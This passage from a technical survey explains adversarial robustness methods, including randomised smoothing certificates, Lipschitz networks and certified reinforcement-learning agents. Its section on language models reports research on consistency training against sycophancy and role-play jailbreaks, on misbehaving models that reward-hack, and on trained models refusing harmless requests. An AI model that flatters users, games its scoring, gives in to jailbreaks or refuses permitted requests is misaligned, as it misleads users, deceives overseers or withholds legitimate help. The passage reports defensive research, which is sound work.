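Training with Gaussian noise helped a great deal against glass blur but slightly hurt performance on defocus blur, so one can't assume that it helps against every mild corruption.

### The average direction and the worst one

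The Jacobian penalty averages over all directions in which an input can change, but an attacker needs only one. As in the earlier weighted sum of pixels, random changes mostly cancel, whereas an attacker can choose changes that add up. For a linear score $w^\top x$ with $d$ inputs, noise has length about $\sigma\sqrt d$ and typically moves the score by $\sigma\|w\|_2$. An attacker's change of the same length in the direction of $w$ moves the score by $\sigma\sqrt d\,\|w\|_2$, which is $\sqrt d$ times as far. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, this factor is about 388.

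The adversary can also match the typical effect of noise with a change 388 times shorter. For $\sigma = 0.1$, that change is about 0.00026 per pixel value, or a fifteenth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

With several outputs, the gap can be smaller. To first order, an adversary's best change of length $\sigma\sqrt d$ moves the output by $\sigma\sqrt d\,s$, where $s$ is the most $J$ can stretch a change of length 1. Typical noise moves it by about $\sigma\|J\|_F$. For $m$ outputs, $\|J\|_F$ lies between $s$ and $\sqrt m\,s$, so the adversary moves the output between $\sqrt{d/m}$ and $\sqrt d$ times as far as typical noise does. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, this ratio is at least 12. Reducing $\|J\|_F$ also reduces $s$, so stability training gives some protection against tiny changes. That protection is far weaker than the network's performance under noise suggests.

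Deep networks are also nonlinear, and random noise can miss changes in their output. Suppose a network's output is constant around an image, except that it changes once the input moves more than $4\sigma$ in one particular direction. Random noise moves the input that far in that direction about three times in 100,000, so the penalty is almost zero. An adversary can do it every time, with a change about 1% as long as typical noise.

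Evidence from attacks also supports this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, report that researchers had proposed training with Gaussian noise as a defence and that later work showed it to be ineffective. Networks built to resist random noise had also failed under attack. Li and colleagues use stability training, but they don't claim that it gives adversarial robustness by itself. Their defence also adds noise when the network is in use, and a guarantee can be proved only for the network combined with that noise.

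Laermann and colleagues report a more favourable result, though on a test they acknowledge is weak. Stability training with Gaussian noise improved accuracy against the one-step gradient attack of Goodfellow and colleagues.

### From noisy images to altered prompts

Language models have a similar weakness. A model may answer a question correctly, then give a wrong answer when the user suggests one, which is called sycophancy. It may also refuse a harmful request but comply when the same request comes inside a role-play, a trick known as a jailbreak. Consistency training applies the idea of stability training to these cases, using an altered prompt in place of the noisy image.

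Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the basic method. The model first answers a clean prompt $x$. Training then makes the same answer $y$ more likely after the altered prompt $\tilde x$, by minimising

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(y_t \mid \tilde x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to each next piece of text. Nobody has to supply the correct answer. The model's original answers stay fixed during training, and this prevents the collapse to a constant output that the task loss prevents in stability training. When Chua and colleagues trained against one kind of bias, eight other kinds also became weaker. The method does need a prompt without the bias, which doesn't always exist. A multiple-choice question, for example, has to list its options in some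 order.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this method on Google's Gemma and Gemini models, along with a version that works on activations, the numbers a network computes internally. That version penalises the squared distance between the activations for the altered prompt and the original model's activations for the clean one. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Gemma 3 27B avoided it 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after training on outputs and 80.1% after training on activations.

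The two versions performed differently on jailbreaks. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | Jailbreak success, ClearHarm | Jailbreak success, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
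| On outputs | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| On activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

Training on outputs nearly stopped the ClearHarm jailbreaks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data, a standard practice they left out here, would reduce these refusals.

Like random noise, a fixed set of altered prompts leaves out cases that an attacker can look for. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a separate language model to write jailbreaks against each defended model. This attacker succeeded on 97% of the harmful requests when the target had no defence. The researchers also changed the training so that the model answers the altered prompt itself, and a frozen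 copy that sees the clean prompt scores each piece of that answer. The model thus gets feedback on what it currently tends to write, instead of imitating answers it wrote before training.

On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the old and new methods did about equally well. Against the trained attacker, the new method kept the success rate near 1% or below. The old method's average was higher, though the paper gives it as 5% in one place and 13% in another. The new method also cut sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for the old one, and did less damage to other abilities. After jailbreak training with the old method, one model, gpt-oss-20b, scored below 10% on all three general benchmarks. The new method needs more computation because the model has to write new answers throughout training.

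Training a network against one kind of alteration can make it more or less robust to another. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, found both effects in Gemma 3 27B. Training on jailbreaks reduced a measure of sycophancy from 1.00 to 0.42, but barely changed the success rate of ClearHarm jailbreaks, which went from 49% to 51%. Training the model to stay calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers raised that rate to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

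Training a model to answer consistently can also reinforce bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods to 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. The best methods reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, in 80% of runs. But every method made sycophancy worse more often than better, reducing it in only 12% to 42% of runs. Africa and Mani hypothesise that consistency training removes bad behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt and strengthens bad behaviour that is already stable. Training models on their own unselected answers produced much of the same improvement in reward hacking, so agreement between answers may not have caused it.

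Irpan and colleagues had guarded against this problem by keeping only examples where the model's answer to the clean prompt was already safe. This filter requires judging which answers are safe, so the method is not entirely free of labels.

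## When does noise give a certificate against attack, and how far does it reach?

Training with noise leaves open whether some untested change to an image will fool the network. Noise can settle the question for small changes, but only if the classifier also adds it when it is in use. Let $f$ be an ordinary classifier, the base classifier. To classify an image $x$, one runs $f$ on many noisy copies of $x$ and returns the most common answer. With an unlimited number of copies, that answer would be

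$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(x+\xi)=c\big), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

This procedure is randomised smoothing, and $g$ is the smoothed classifier. A slightly altered image has almost the same distribution of noisy copies as the original, so the votes can't change much. If the winning class leads by enough, no change within a certain distance, called the certified radius, can overturn the result.

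The guarantee holds for any base classifier, but training affects how large the lead is. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that smoothing with $\sigma = 0.5$ classified 56.5% of ImageNet images correctly when the base classifier had trained on noisy images. Without such training, the figure was 0.4%, which left hardly any correct predictions to certify.

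### A first bound

Lécuyer and colleagues were the first to prove a guarantee of this kind, using tools from research on data privacy. Li and colleagues then proved a stronger one with the Rényi divergence, which measures how far a distribution $Q$ is from a distribution $P$ by averaging a power of the likelihood ratio. For an order $a > 1$, it is

$$D_a(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac{1}{a-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\left(\frac{Q}{P}\right)^{a}\right].$$

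Their argument has three steps.

1. The noisy copies of $x$ and those of an altered image $x+\delta$ follow two normal distributions with the same spread. The divergence between them is $a\|\delta\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$.
2. Running $f$ on the copies can't increase the divergence, so the two sets of vote shares differ by at most this much.
3. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two largest vote shares for $x$. The winner can change only if the divergence is at least

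$$-\log\!\left(1-p_1-p_2+2\Big(\tfrac12\big(p_1^{1-a}+p_2^{1-a}\big)\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-a}}\right).$$

If the divergence in step 1 is below this threshold, the winner stays the same. Solving for the length of $\delta$ gives a radius for each order $a$, and the certificate is the largest of these radii. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the best order is about 1.5 and the certified radius is about 0.52.

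A bigger lead gives a larger radius, so Li and colleagues trained the base classifier with the stability loss to make its votes agree more often. They call this method Stability Training with Noise. They also show that Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than normal noise, gives a certificate for changes of limited L1 size.

### The exact radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify. Suppose class A wins with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up, class B, has probability $p_B$. Then no change shorter than

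$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

The proof looks for the worst base classifier that would produce these votes.

1. Fix a change $\delta$. All we know about $f$ is that it answers A on a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$. We want the lowest share of A answers it could give on the noisy copies of $x+\delta$.
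2. For any noisy image $z$, compare how likely it is as a copy of $x+\delta$ and as a copy of $x$. The likelihood ratio is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^\top(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$.

3. The worst classifier answers A where this ratio is lowest. If it answered A on some region with a higher ratio instead, swapping that region for an equally probable one with a lower ratio would leave the votes at $x$ unchanged and reduce the A votes at $x+\delta$. Statisticians know this exchange argument as the Neyman-Pearson lemma.
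4. The worst classifier is therefore linear. It answers A on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$.
5. Moving the centre of the noise by $\delta$ brings it closer to that boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$. The share of A votes falls to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$.
6. By the same argument, the share of B votes can rise to at most $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$. Class A still wins as long as the value in step 5 is larger, which means $\|\delta\|_2 < R$.

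For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so

$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.$$

A change of length 0.32 could reduce A's share from 90% to 74% at worst, and a change of length 0.64, the certified radius, could make the two classes tie. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the noise has a typical length of about 194, some 300 times the certified radius.

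Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone can't guarantee a radius larger than $R$, because for any longer change, some base classifier has the same vote shares at $x$ and a different winner at the altered image. Real networks may withstand larger changes, but proving it requires knowing more about them than their vote shares. If the base classifier is linear and there are two classes, smoothing doesn't change its answers, and $R$ is exactly the distance to its decision boundary.

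### Counting votes

Nobody can compute a deep network's vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from samples using the following procedure.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence limit for $p_A$ that is too high with a probability of at most 0.1%.
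4. If the limit is 50% or less, abstain. Otherwise, return the candidate with a radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}$ of the limit.

The last step bounds $p_B$ above by $1 - p_A$, which simplifies the formula and never overstates the radius. Step 2 uses fresh copies because the copies that selected the candidate would give a biased estimate of its share.

Taking more samples can greatly increase the certified radius, even at the same vote share. With $\sigma = 0.5$, 90 votes out of 100 certify a radius of only 0.38, while 90,000 out of 100,000 certify 0.63, close to the ideal 0.64. The 0.1% limits the chance that random sampling makes the estimate too high, and is not the probability that an attack succeeds. If the estimate is sound, the guarantee covers every change within the radius.

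Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all $n$ copies get the same answer, the true share could be slightly below 1. If $\tau$ is the accepted probability of error, the best lower limit on that share is $\tau^{1/n}$. For $n = 100{,}000$ and $\tau = 0.001$, the limit is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$. This cap applies even to a classifier that gives every image the same answer and so can't be attacked. With the same $\tau$, a radius of $4\sigma$ needs about 218,000 unanimous votes, and $5\sigma$ needs about 24 million.

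Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time. Predicting a label without a certificate requires far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to call. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

An attacker can exploit these abstentions. A change slightly smaller than the certified radius may leave the right class with just over half of the votes. The ideal smoothed classifier would still answer correctly, but one that relies on a limited sample would often abstain.

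### What stability training adds

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers by noise augmentation. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) compared this with stability training on CIFAR-10, using the same network design, training settings and noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ for both. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a classifier gets right with a certified radius at least that large. Stability training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 3 percentage points but raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 by 13 points.

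The formula may explain why the gain came at a large radius. A radius of 0.5 is $2\sigma$ here, so the winning class needs almost 98% of the votes, and the stability penalty pushes the votes towards unanimity. With a larger network, noise augmentation did better at radii below 0.25 and stability training did better above 0.25. Carmon and colleagues used a single weight for the penalty, so the comparison might come out differently with other weights.

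Adding 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels guessed by an ordinary network, raised certified accuracy by another 3 to 5 points. Robustness partly means giving the same answer for slightly altered versions of an image, and a network can learn this even if a few of the labels are wrong.

Another approach, denoised smoothing, removes the noise before classification. A second network cleans each noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier then labels it. The theorem still applies, because the denoiser and classifier together form a base classifier. Recent versions use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, point out that these models estimate the noise slightly wrong, so the cleaned images differ from those the classifier trained on. They searched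 for the noise that causes the most harmful errors and trained the classifier on the resulting images. This improved certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used the best noise level for each radius and certified 49% of a sample of 500 ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The classifier used at radius 3.0 needed $\sigma = 1$ and was 44% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 67% for the classifier used at radius 0.5.

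Lin and colleagues compared several newer methods with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100,000 samples. UCAN, which Hong and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses asymmetric noise.

| Method | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, network trained without noise | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 123.5 |
| Smoothing, network trained with noise | 56.5% | 45.4% | 34.6% | 123.5 |
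| UCAN, network trained with noise | 65.3% | 58.9% | 50.1% | 121.6 |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 67.0% | 58.2% | 46.5% | 10.8 |

Laplace-bridged smoothing, Lin and colleagues' own method, is fast because it runs the network once on the clean image instead of running it on noisy images. During that run, it computes how the network's internal features would respond to a tiny change. It treats that response as linear, which gives an approximate normal distribution for the class scores under noise. The method then replaces the normal distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities, and draws the 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, this reduced the time for a CIFAR-10 image from 691 seconds to 1.4.

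The resulting radius is not a certificate in Cohen and colleagues' sense, because the confidence limit covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution but not the error from treating the network as linear. Lin and colleagues do bound the error of the Dirichlet step, assuming the scores vary little under noise.

Their CIFAR-10 results suggest that the remaining error can be large. For networks trained without noise, ordinary smoothing scored 8.4% at radius 0 and the Laplace-bridged method scored 85.4%. Ordinary smoothing counts 100,000 real votes, which measures the shares almost exactly. If both figures describe the same network, the approximation must be badly wrong about how that network behaves under noise. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ is probably too large for a linear approximation. Until someone bounds this error, these radii are better read as estimates.

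Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the computation by accepting a weaker guarantee. They replace the full certificate with a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on held-out images so that, on average over future inputs, the test accepts an answer that an attack has changed at most 5% of the time. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, full smoothing certified 70.1% of answers using 1,950 runs of the network per image. The quick test accepted 56.1% using one run, plus 50 runs to choose the answer. Applying the full certificate to the images the test rejected raised the share to 72.4%, at an average of 779 runs per image. Because the 5% limit is an average over all inputs, it may not hold for a particular image or class.

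Another approach needs no noise. It uses a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output never changes by more than its input does. The network's lead at an image therefore sets a minimum distance that an attacker must move the image to change the prediction. A chain of layers is 1-Lipschitz if every layer is, but the resulting minimum is useful only if the layers don't shrink differences much. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds a network mainly from rotations and reflections, which preserve length, and from shifts that move features to neighbouring positions. Its certificate takes one run of the network and has no probability of error.

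Earlier networks of this kind were small, but LipNeXt has up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, one LipNeXt model reached a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1.0, up from 14.2% for an earlier model, and a separately trained LipNeXt reached 41.2% at radius 0.14. Smoothing still gives higher certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues had 37% at radius 1.0 seven years earlier, and Zargarbashi and colleagues' full smoothing reached 56.1% at radius 0.14. The largest LipNeXt also takes a lot of computation to train, at about 18 minutes per pass through the data on a machine with eight H100 processors. But that training is done only once, whereas smoothing needs thousands of runs for every image it certifies.

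Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. They also argue that reducing this chance would take many more samples, but this is too strong. When 90,000 of 100,000 votes agree, lowering the accepted error from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the radius by less than 1%. When the votes are unanimous, the cap on the radius falls from $3.8\sigma$ to $3.6\sigma$. The computation needed for the 100,000 runs is the more serious objection.

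### Many pixels, small changes

All these radii are L2 lengths, and they offer little protection against a change spread over the whole image. Changing each of $d$ pixel values by $\epsilon$ gives an L2 length of $\epsilon\sqrt d$, so a certified L2 radius of $R$ covers L-infinity changes only up to

$$\epsilon = \frac{R}{\sqrt d}.$$

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt d$ is about 388, so the example's radius of 0.64 covers changes of only 0.00165 per value, or 0.42 of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, so an L2 radius of 0.435 covers changes of two such steps per value. Carmon and colleagues used this conversion to certify 63.8% of CIFAR-10 images against L-infinity changes of 2/255.

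Increasing the noise is not an easy way to certify against larger attacks. RobustBench tests its ImageNet models against L-infinity attacks of 4/255, which can have an L2 length of up to 6.1. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying that radius would take $\sigma = 1.6$, more than the whole range from black to white.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that a wide class of noise distributions can't improve on the rate at which the certifiable radius shrinks under normal noise. They considered noise drawn independently for each pixel from the same distribution. For the $L_p$ norm, which sums the $p$-th powers of the changes and takes the $p$-th root, the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as $1/d^{1/2-1/p}$ when $p > 2$. For L-infinity this is $1/\sqrt d$, the same rate as for normal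 noise. The radius shrinks because each pixel gives a little evidence of whether the image has moved, and with independent noise the evidence adds up, so hiding the same small shift in more pixels takes more noise on each one.

In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) proved that in high dimensions, no smoothing method whose certificate uses only the vote shares can give useful certified accuracy against L-infinity changes larger than some constant times $1/\sqrt d$. This limit holds even if the noise isn't independent.

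These general results don't account for how much information neighbouring pixels in a photograph share. Cohen and colleagues note that a larger version of a picture stays recognisable under more noise. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224-pixel image into a 56-pixel one and divides the noise by four. The larger image can therefore take four times the noise, which gives four times the L2 radius. Since $\sqrt d$ is also four times as large, the L-infinity radius stays the same at the higher resolution.

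Both limits apply to certificates that use only how often the base classifier gives each answer, so certificates that use more information can avoid them. One option is to measure the votes under a second noise distribution as well. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) proves that this can give an L2 radius that grows with $\sqrt d$, which would keep the L-infinity radius from shrinking. The result requires the base classifier to be right on nearly all noisy copies within a typical distance of the image. Another option is to use the network's structure, as LipNeXt does, although its certificates are also for L2 changes.

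### Is a certified answer a safe one?

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, which doesn't make it correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the word "certified" hides this difference and may give users a false sense of security. The radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, so if the answer is wrong, every input within the radius gets the same wrong answer. They give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class 75% of the votes, which would certify every image at a radius of 0.34 with $\sigma = 0.5$.

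Such mistakes are common in practice. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' test of full smoothing on ImageNet, 70.1% of answers had a certificate at radius 0.14, but only 56.1% were both certified and correct, so one in five certified answers was wrong even without an attack.

Cullen and colleagues also point out that an attacked image can have its own certificate. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a panda enough that the smoothed classifier firmly answers "gibbon". The certificate then guarantees that small changes to the attacked picture won't change that answer. The defender sees only the received image and its certified radius, so Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate can't show whether an attack has taken place.

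The best reply starts from the attacker's budget. Suppose the attacker can move an image by at most $r$, and the received image $\tilde x$ has a certified radius greater than $r$. The clean image $x$ is then within $r$ of $\tilde x$, and the certificate covers everything within that distance, so

$$\|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le r < R(\tilde x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g(x) = g(\tilde x).$$

An attack within the budget can't both change the classifier's answer and leave a certificate larger than the budget. So if the certificate for the image the defender receives is larger than the budget, the defender knows the classifier would have given the same answer on the clean image, even without seeing it. Zargarbashi and colleagues build their threat model on this argument. They add that some attacks aren't symmetric, so the certificate has to cover the reverse of what the attacker does. If an attacker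 can insert words into a text, for example, the certificate has to cover deletions.

The reply means that a certificate carries information about attacks, contrary to the broadest version of Cullen and colleagues' claim. They accept that the classifier's answer can't change if the attacker is known to stay within the certified distance. But that answer may have been wrong for the clean image, and the panda's attacker may have exceeded the budget. A budget in the wrong norm doesn't help either, since an attacker can shift or rotate the picture or change every pixel slightly. A person who can upload any image has no reason to stay within an L2 distance of 0.64, so a defender who relies on the certificate needs some other reason to believe that the attacker will.

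## Can noise certificates cover agents and language models?

A smoothed classifier gives one answer to one image. An agent, such as a delivery robot or a program that plays a video game, observes and acts repeatedly, often hundreds of times in one episode. Suppose an attacker can slightly alter what the robot sees, but not the street itself. If one altered image makes the robot turn left instead of right, it ends up in a different street and all its later observations differ. Certificates for the images along the original route don't cover the images along the new route. The attacker can also watch what the robot does and adapt the next alteration to it.

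### Penalising changes in behaviour

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained agents with a penalty similar to the one in stability training. For each state $s$, the penalty is the largest change in the policy's behaviour over $B(s)$, the set of observations that an attacker could show the agent. It therefore uses the worst observation in the set, not a random one as in stability training.

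A theorem motivates the penalty. Let $V(s)$ be the expected total reward from state $s$, where a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its value, and let $r_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward in one step. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. Then

$$\max_s\big\{V(s)-V_{\text{attacked}}(s)\big\} \le 2\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right) r_{\max}\;\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big).$$

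For $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound multiplies the distance by $19{,}802\,r_{\max}$. The total reward always lies between $-100\,r_{\max}$ and $100\,r_{\max}$, so no attack can reduce it by more than $200\,r_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only if the action probabilities change by less than about 1% in every state.

In practice the penalty helped a great deal. The table shows average rewards for three simulated walking robots under the strongest of five attacks in each case.

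| Robot | Ordinary training, no attack | Random noise | Strongest attack | With penalty, no attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

As with images, random noise did little harm to ordinary agents, but deliberately chosen changes did a lot. Training on attacked observations works for classifiers but failed for these agents. When the Hopper agent was attacked in half of its training steps, it scored only 174, even when it was not attacked during testing.

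These results are measurements, and an agent can score well under attack without any proof that it is robust. In the video game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 cut an ordinary agent's score from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum. One agent trained with the penalty kept its score of 21 under the same attack, but when Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that its actions could not change, they failed for every action.

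### One budget for the whole episode

An agent can survive some wrong actions. In Pong, a bad move matters much less when the ball is far from the paddle. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, by Kumar, Levine and Feizi, therefore certifies the total reward and lets individual actions change. The agent adds fresh normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation and acts on the noisy version. The attacker chooses a change $\epsilon_t$ at each step, using everything that has happened so far, within one budget:

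$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\epsilon_t\|_2^2} \le B.$$

Suppose the agent reaches some goal, such as a reward above a threshold, with probability $p$ when nobody attacks. Under any attack within the budget, the probability is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big).$$

A robot that delivers on time in 90% of its noisy trips with $\sigma = 0.5$ would still do so in at least 78% of trips for $B = 0.25$, 61% for $B = 0.5$ and 24% for $B = 1$.

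The formula is the same as for the votes of a smoothed image classifier, but the proof for classifiers doesn't apply here. The agent's actions reveal something about the noise it has just added, and the attacker can use this to choose the next change. As a result, the noisy observations in an attacked episode no longer follow a shifted normal distribution. The new proof has four steps.

1. An attacker who chooses at random does no better than the best of the fixed rules being mixed, so it is enough to consider fixed rules.
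2. Compare the probability of a complete record of an episode with and without the attack. After the same history of noisy observations, the agent and its surroundings behave in the same way in both cases, so their probabilities cancel. The likelihood ratio depends only on the noise.
3. Look at the last two changes. Once everything earlier is fixed, the noise spreads equally in all directions, so only the combined length of these changes matters. Moving all of that length into the earlier change leaves the worst-case probability the same.
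4. Repeat this back to the start of the episode. The attack is now a single change of length $B$ to the first observation, and the Gaussian calculation for one image applies.

The same bound also guarantees a minimum average reward under attack. If a robot delivers up to three parcels, the average number delivered is the sum of the probabilities of delivering at least one, at least two and all three. With probabilities of 99%, 90% and 50%, the average is 2.39. For $B = \sigma$, the bound guarantees probabilities of at least 91%, 61% and 16% under attack, so the average is at least 1.68.

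Kumar, Levine and Feizi tested the method on four games, estimating rewards from 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence. Smoothed agents' certified average reward was higher than what undefended agents scored under attack in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, and in a single round of Pong, which lasts about 100 steps. Smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed, but the researchers could not tell whether the certificate was loose or their attack was weak.

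Smoothing adds almost no computation while the agent is in use, because it needs only one noisy copy of each observation. Certifying the agent takes much more computation. At about 0.46 seconds per round, 10,000 rounds of Pong take about 77 minutes.

The certificate failed on a full game of Pong, which continues until one player has scored 21 goals. No better bound is possible without knowing more about the game, because in some games the first observation decides everything. In Pong, however, a mistake in one round hardly affects the next. An attacker who makes a change of size 0.1 in each of 25 rounds needs a total ℓ2 budget of only 0.5, but a certificate for that budget must also cover an attacker who uses all of it on one crucial observation. Covering longer games would take more noise on every frame, and a longer game doesn't help the agent see the ball through that noise.

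Noise can also make an agent perform too poorly to use. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) tested smoothing on agents that have to find their way without colliding. Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.10$ reduced the success rate without an attack to about 65% for every training method. The researchers therefore chose to deploy the agents without smoothing, and the certificate doesn't apply to unsmoothed agents.

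### A limit at every step

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, give the attacker a limit of $\varepsilon$ on each observation instead of a shared budget. They study agents that estimate the value of each action and choose the highest. Averaging these estimates over noisy copies of the observation gives a certified radius for the action:

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(v_1) - \Phi^{-1}(v_2)\Big),$$

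where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest average values, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and values of 0.6 and 0.5, the radius is 0.06. Vote shares of 90% and 10% gave an image classifier ten times as much. An agent can therefore have small radii whenever two actions are almost equally good, even if choosing the wrong one would do little harm.

If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than every radius along a route and the surroundings are fully predictable, no action changes and the reward stays the same. For a larger $\varepsilon$, Wu and colleagues list every action that an attack could cause, follow all the resulting routes and take the lowest reward. This covers attackers who adapt, but the number of routes can grow very quickly. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps give more than a million routes. The search also works only in surroundings without randomness, which excludes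 most real streets.

Another of their bounds covers the whole episode. Over $H$ steps, changes of up to $\varepsilon$ each can have a combined length of up to $\varepsilon\sqrt H$. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the reward without an attack over 100 steps, but only at least the 2nd percentile over 400. The proof assumes the changes are fixed in advance, but the policy smoothing theorem with $B = \varepsilon\sqrt H$ gives the same bound for attackers who adapt.

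Wu and colleagues used their certificates to compare nine training methods. How much they could certify depended heavily on the game. In Freeway, agents tolerated noise of up to $\sigma = 1$, while in Pong the suitable range for most was 0.01 to 0.03. The route search certified a useful reward in Pong only against small attacks. Where the certificates were strong, they often exactly matched the reward under an actual attack, and in those cases a better proof could not have improved them.

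### Changes that build up

A hacked sensor might drift steadily away from the truth. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, model this by linking each change $p_t$ to the one before:

$$\|p_t - p_{t-1}\| \le \bar\epsilon_t, \qquad \bar\epsilon_t = \bar\epsilon_{t-1} + \alpha\|p_{t-1}\|.$$

The larger the last change, the further the next one can move. If the first change is 0.1, with $\bar\epsilon_0 = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the next three can reach 0.21, 0.34 and 0.51.

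TCRL trains agents to earn rewards while keeping a safety cost below a limit. In tests on four tasks, it reduced the safety cost under linked attacks by a factor of up to 190.77 compared with existing methods, and raised the reward by a factor of up to 1.34. These are the best cases, and a ratio of costs can be very large when the smaller cost is close to zero.

TCRL's robustness to linked attacks has been measured but not proved. Xu and colleagues prove that a recursion finds the worst-case cost when every observation stays within a fixed distance of the truth, which would include any linked attack within that distance. But the method trains a network to approximate this cost, and the theorem doesn't bound the network's error.

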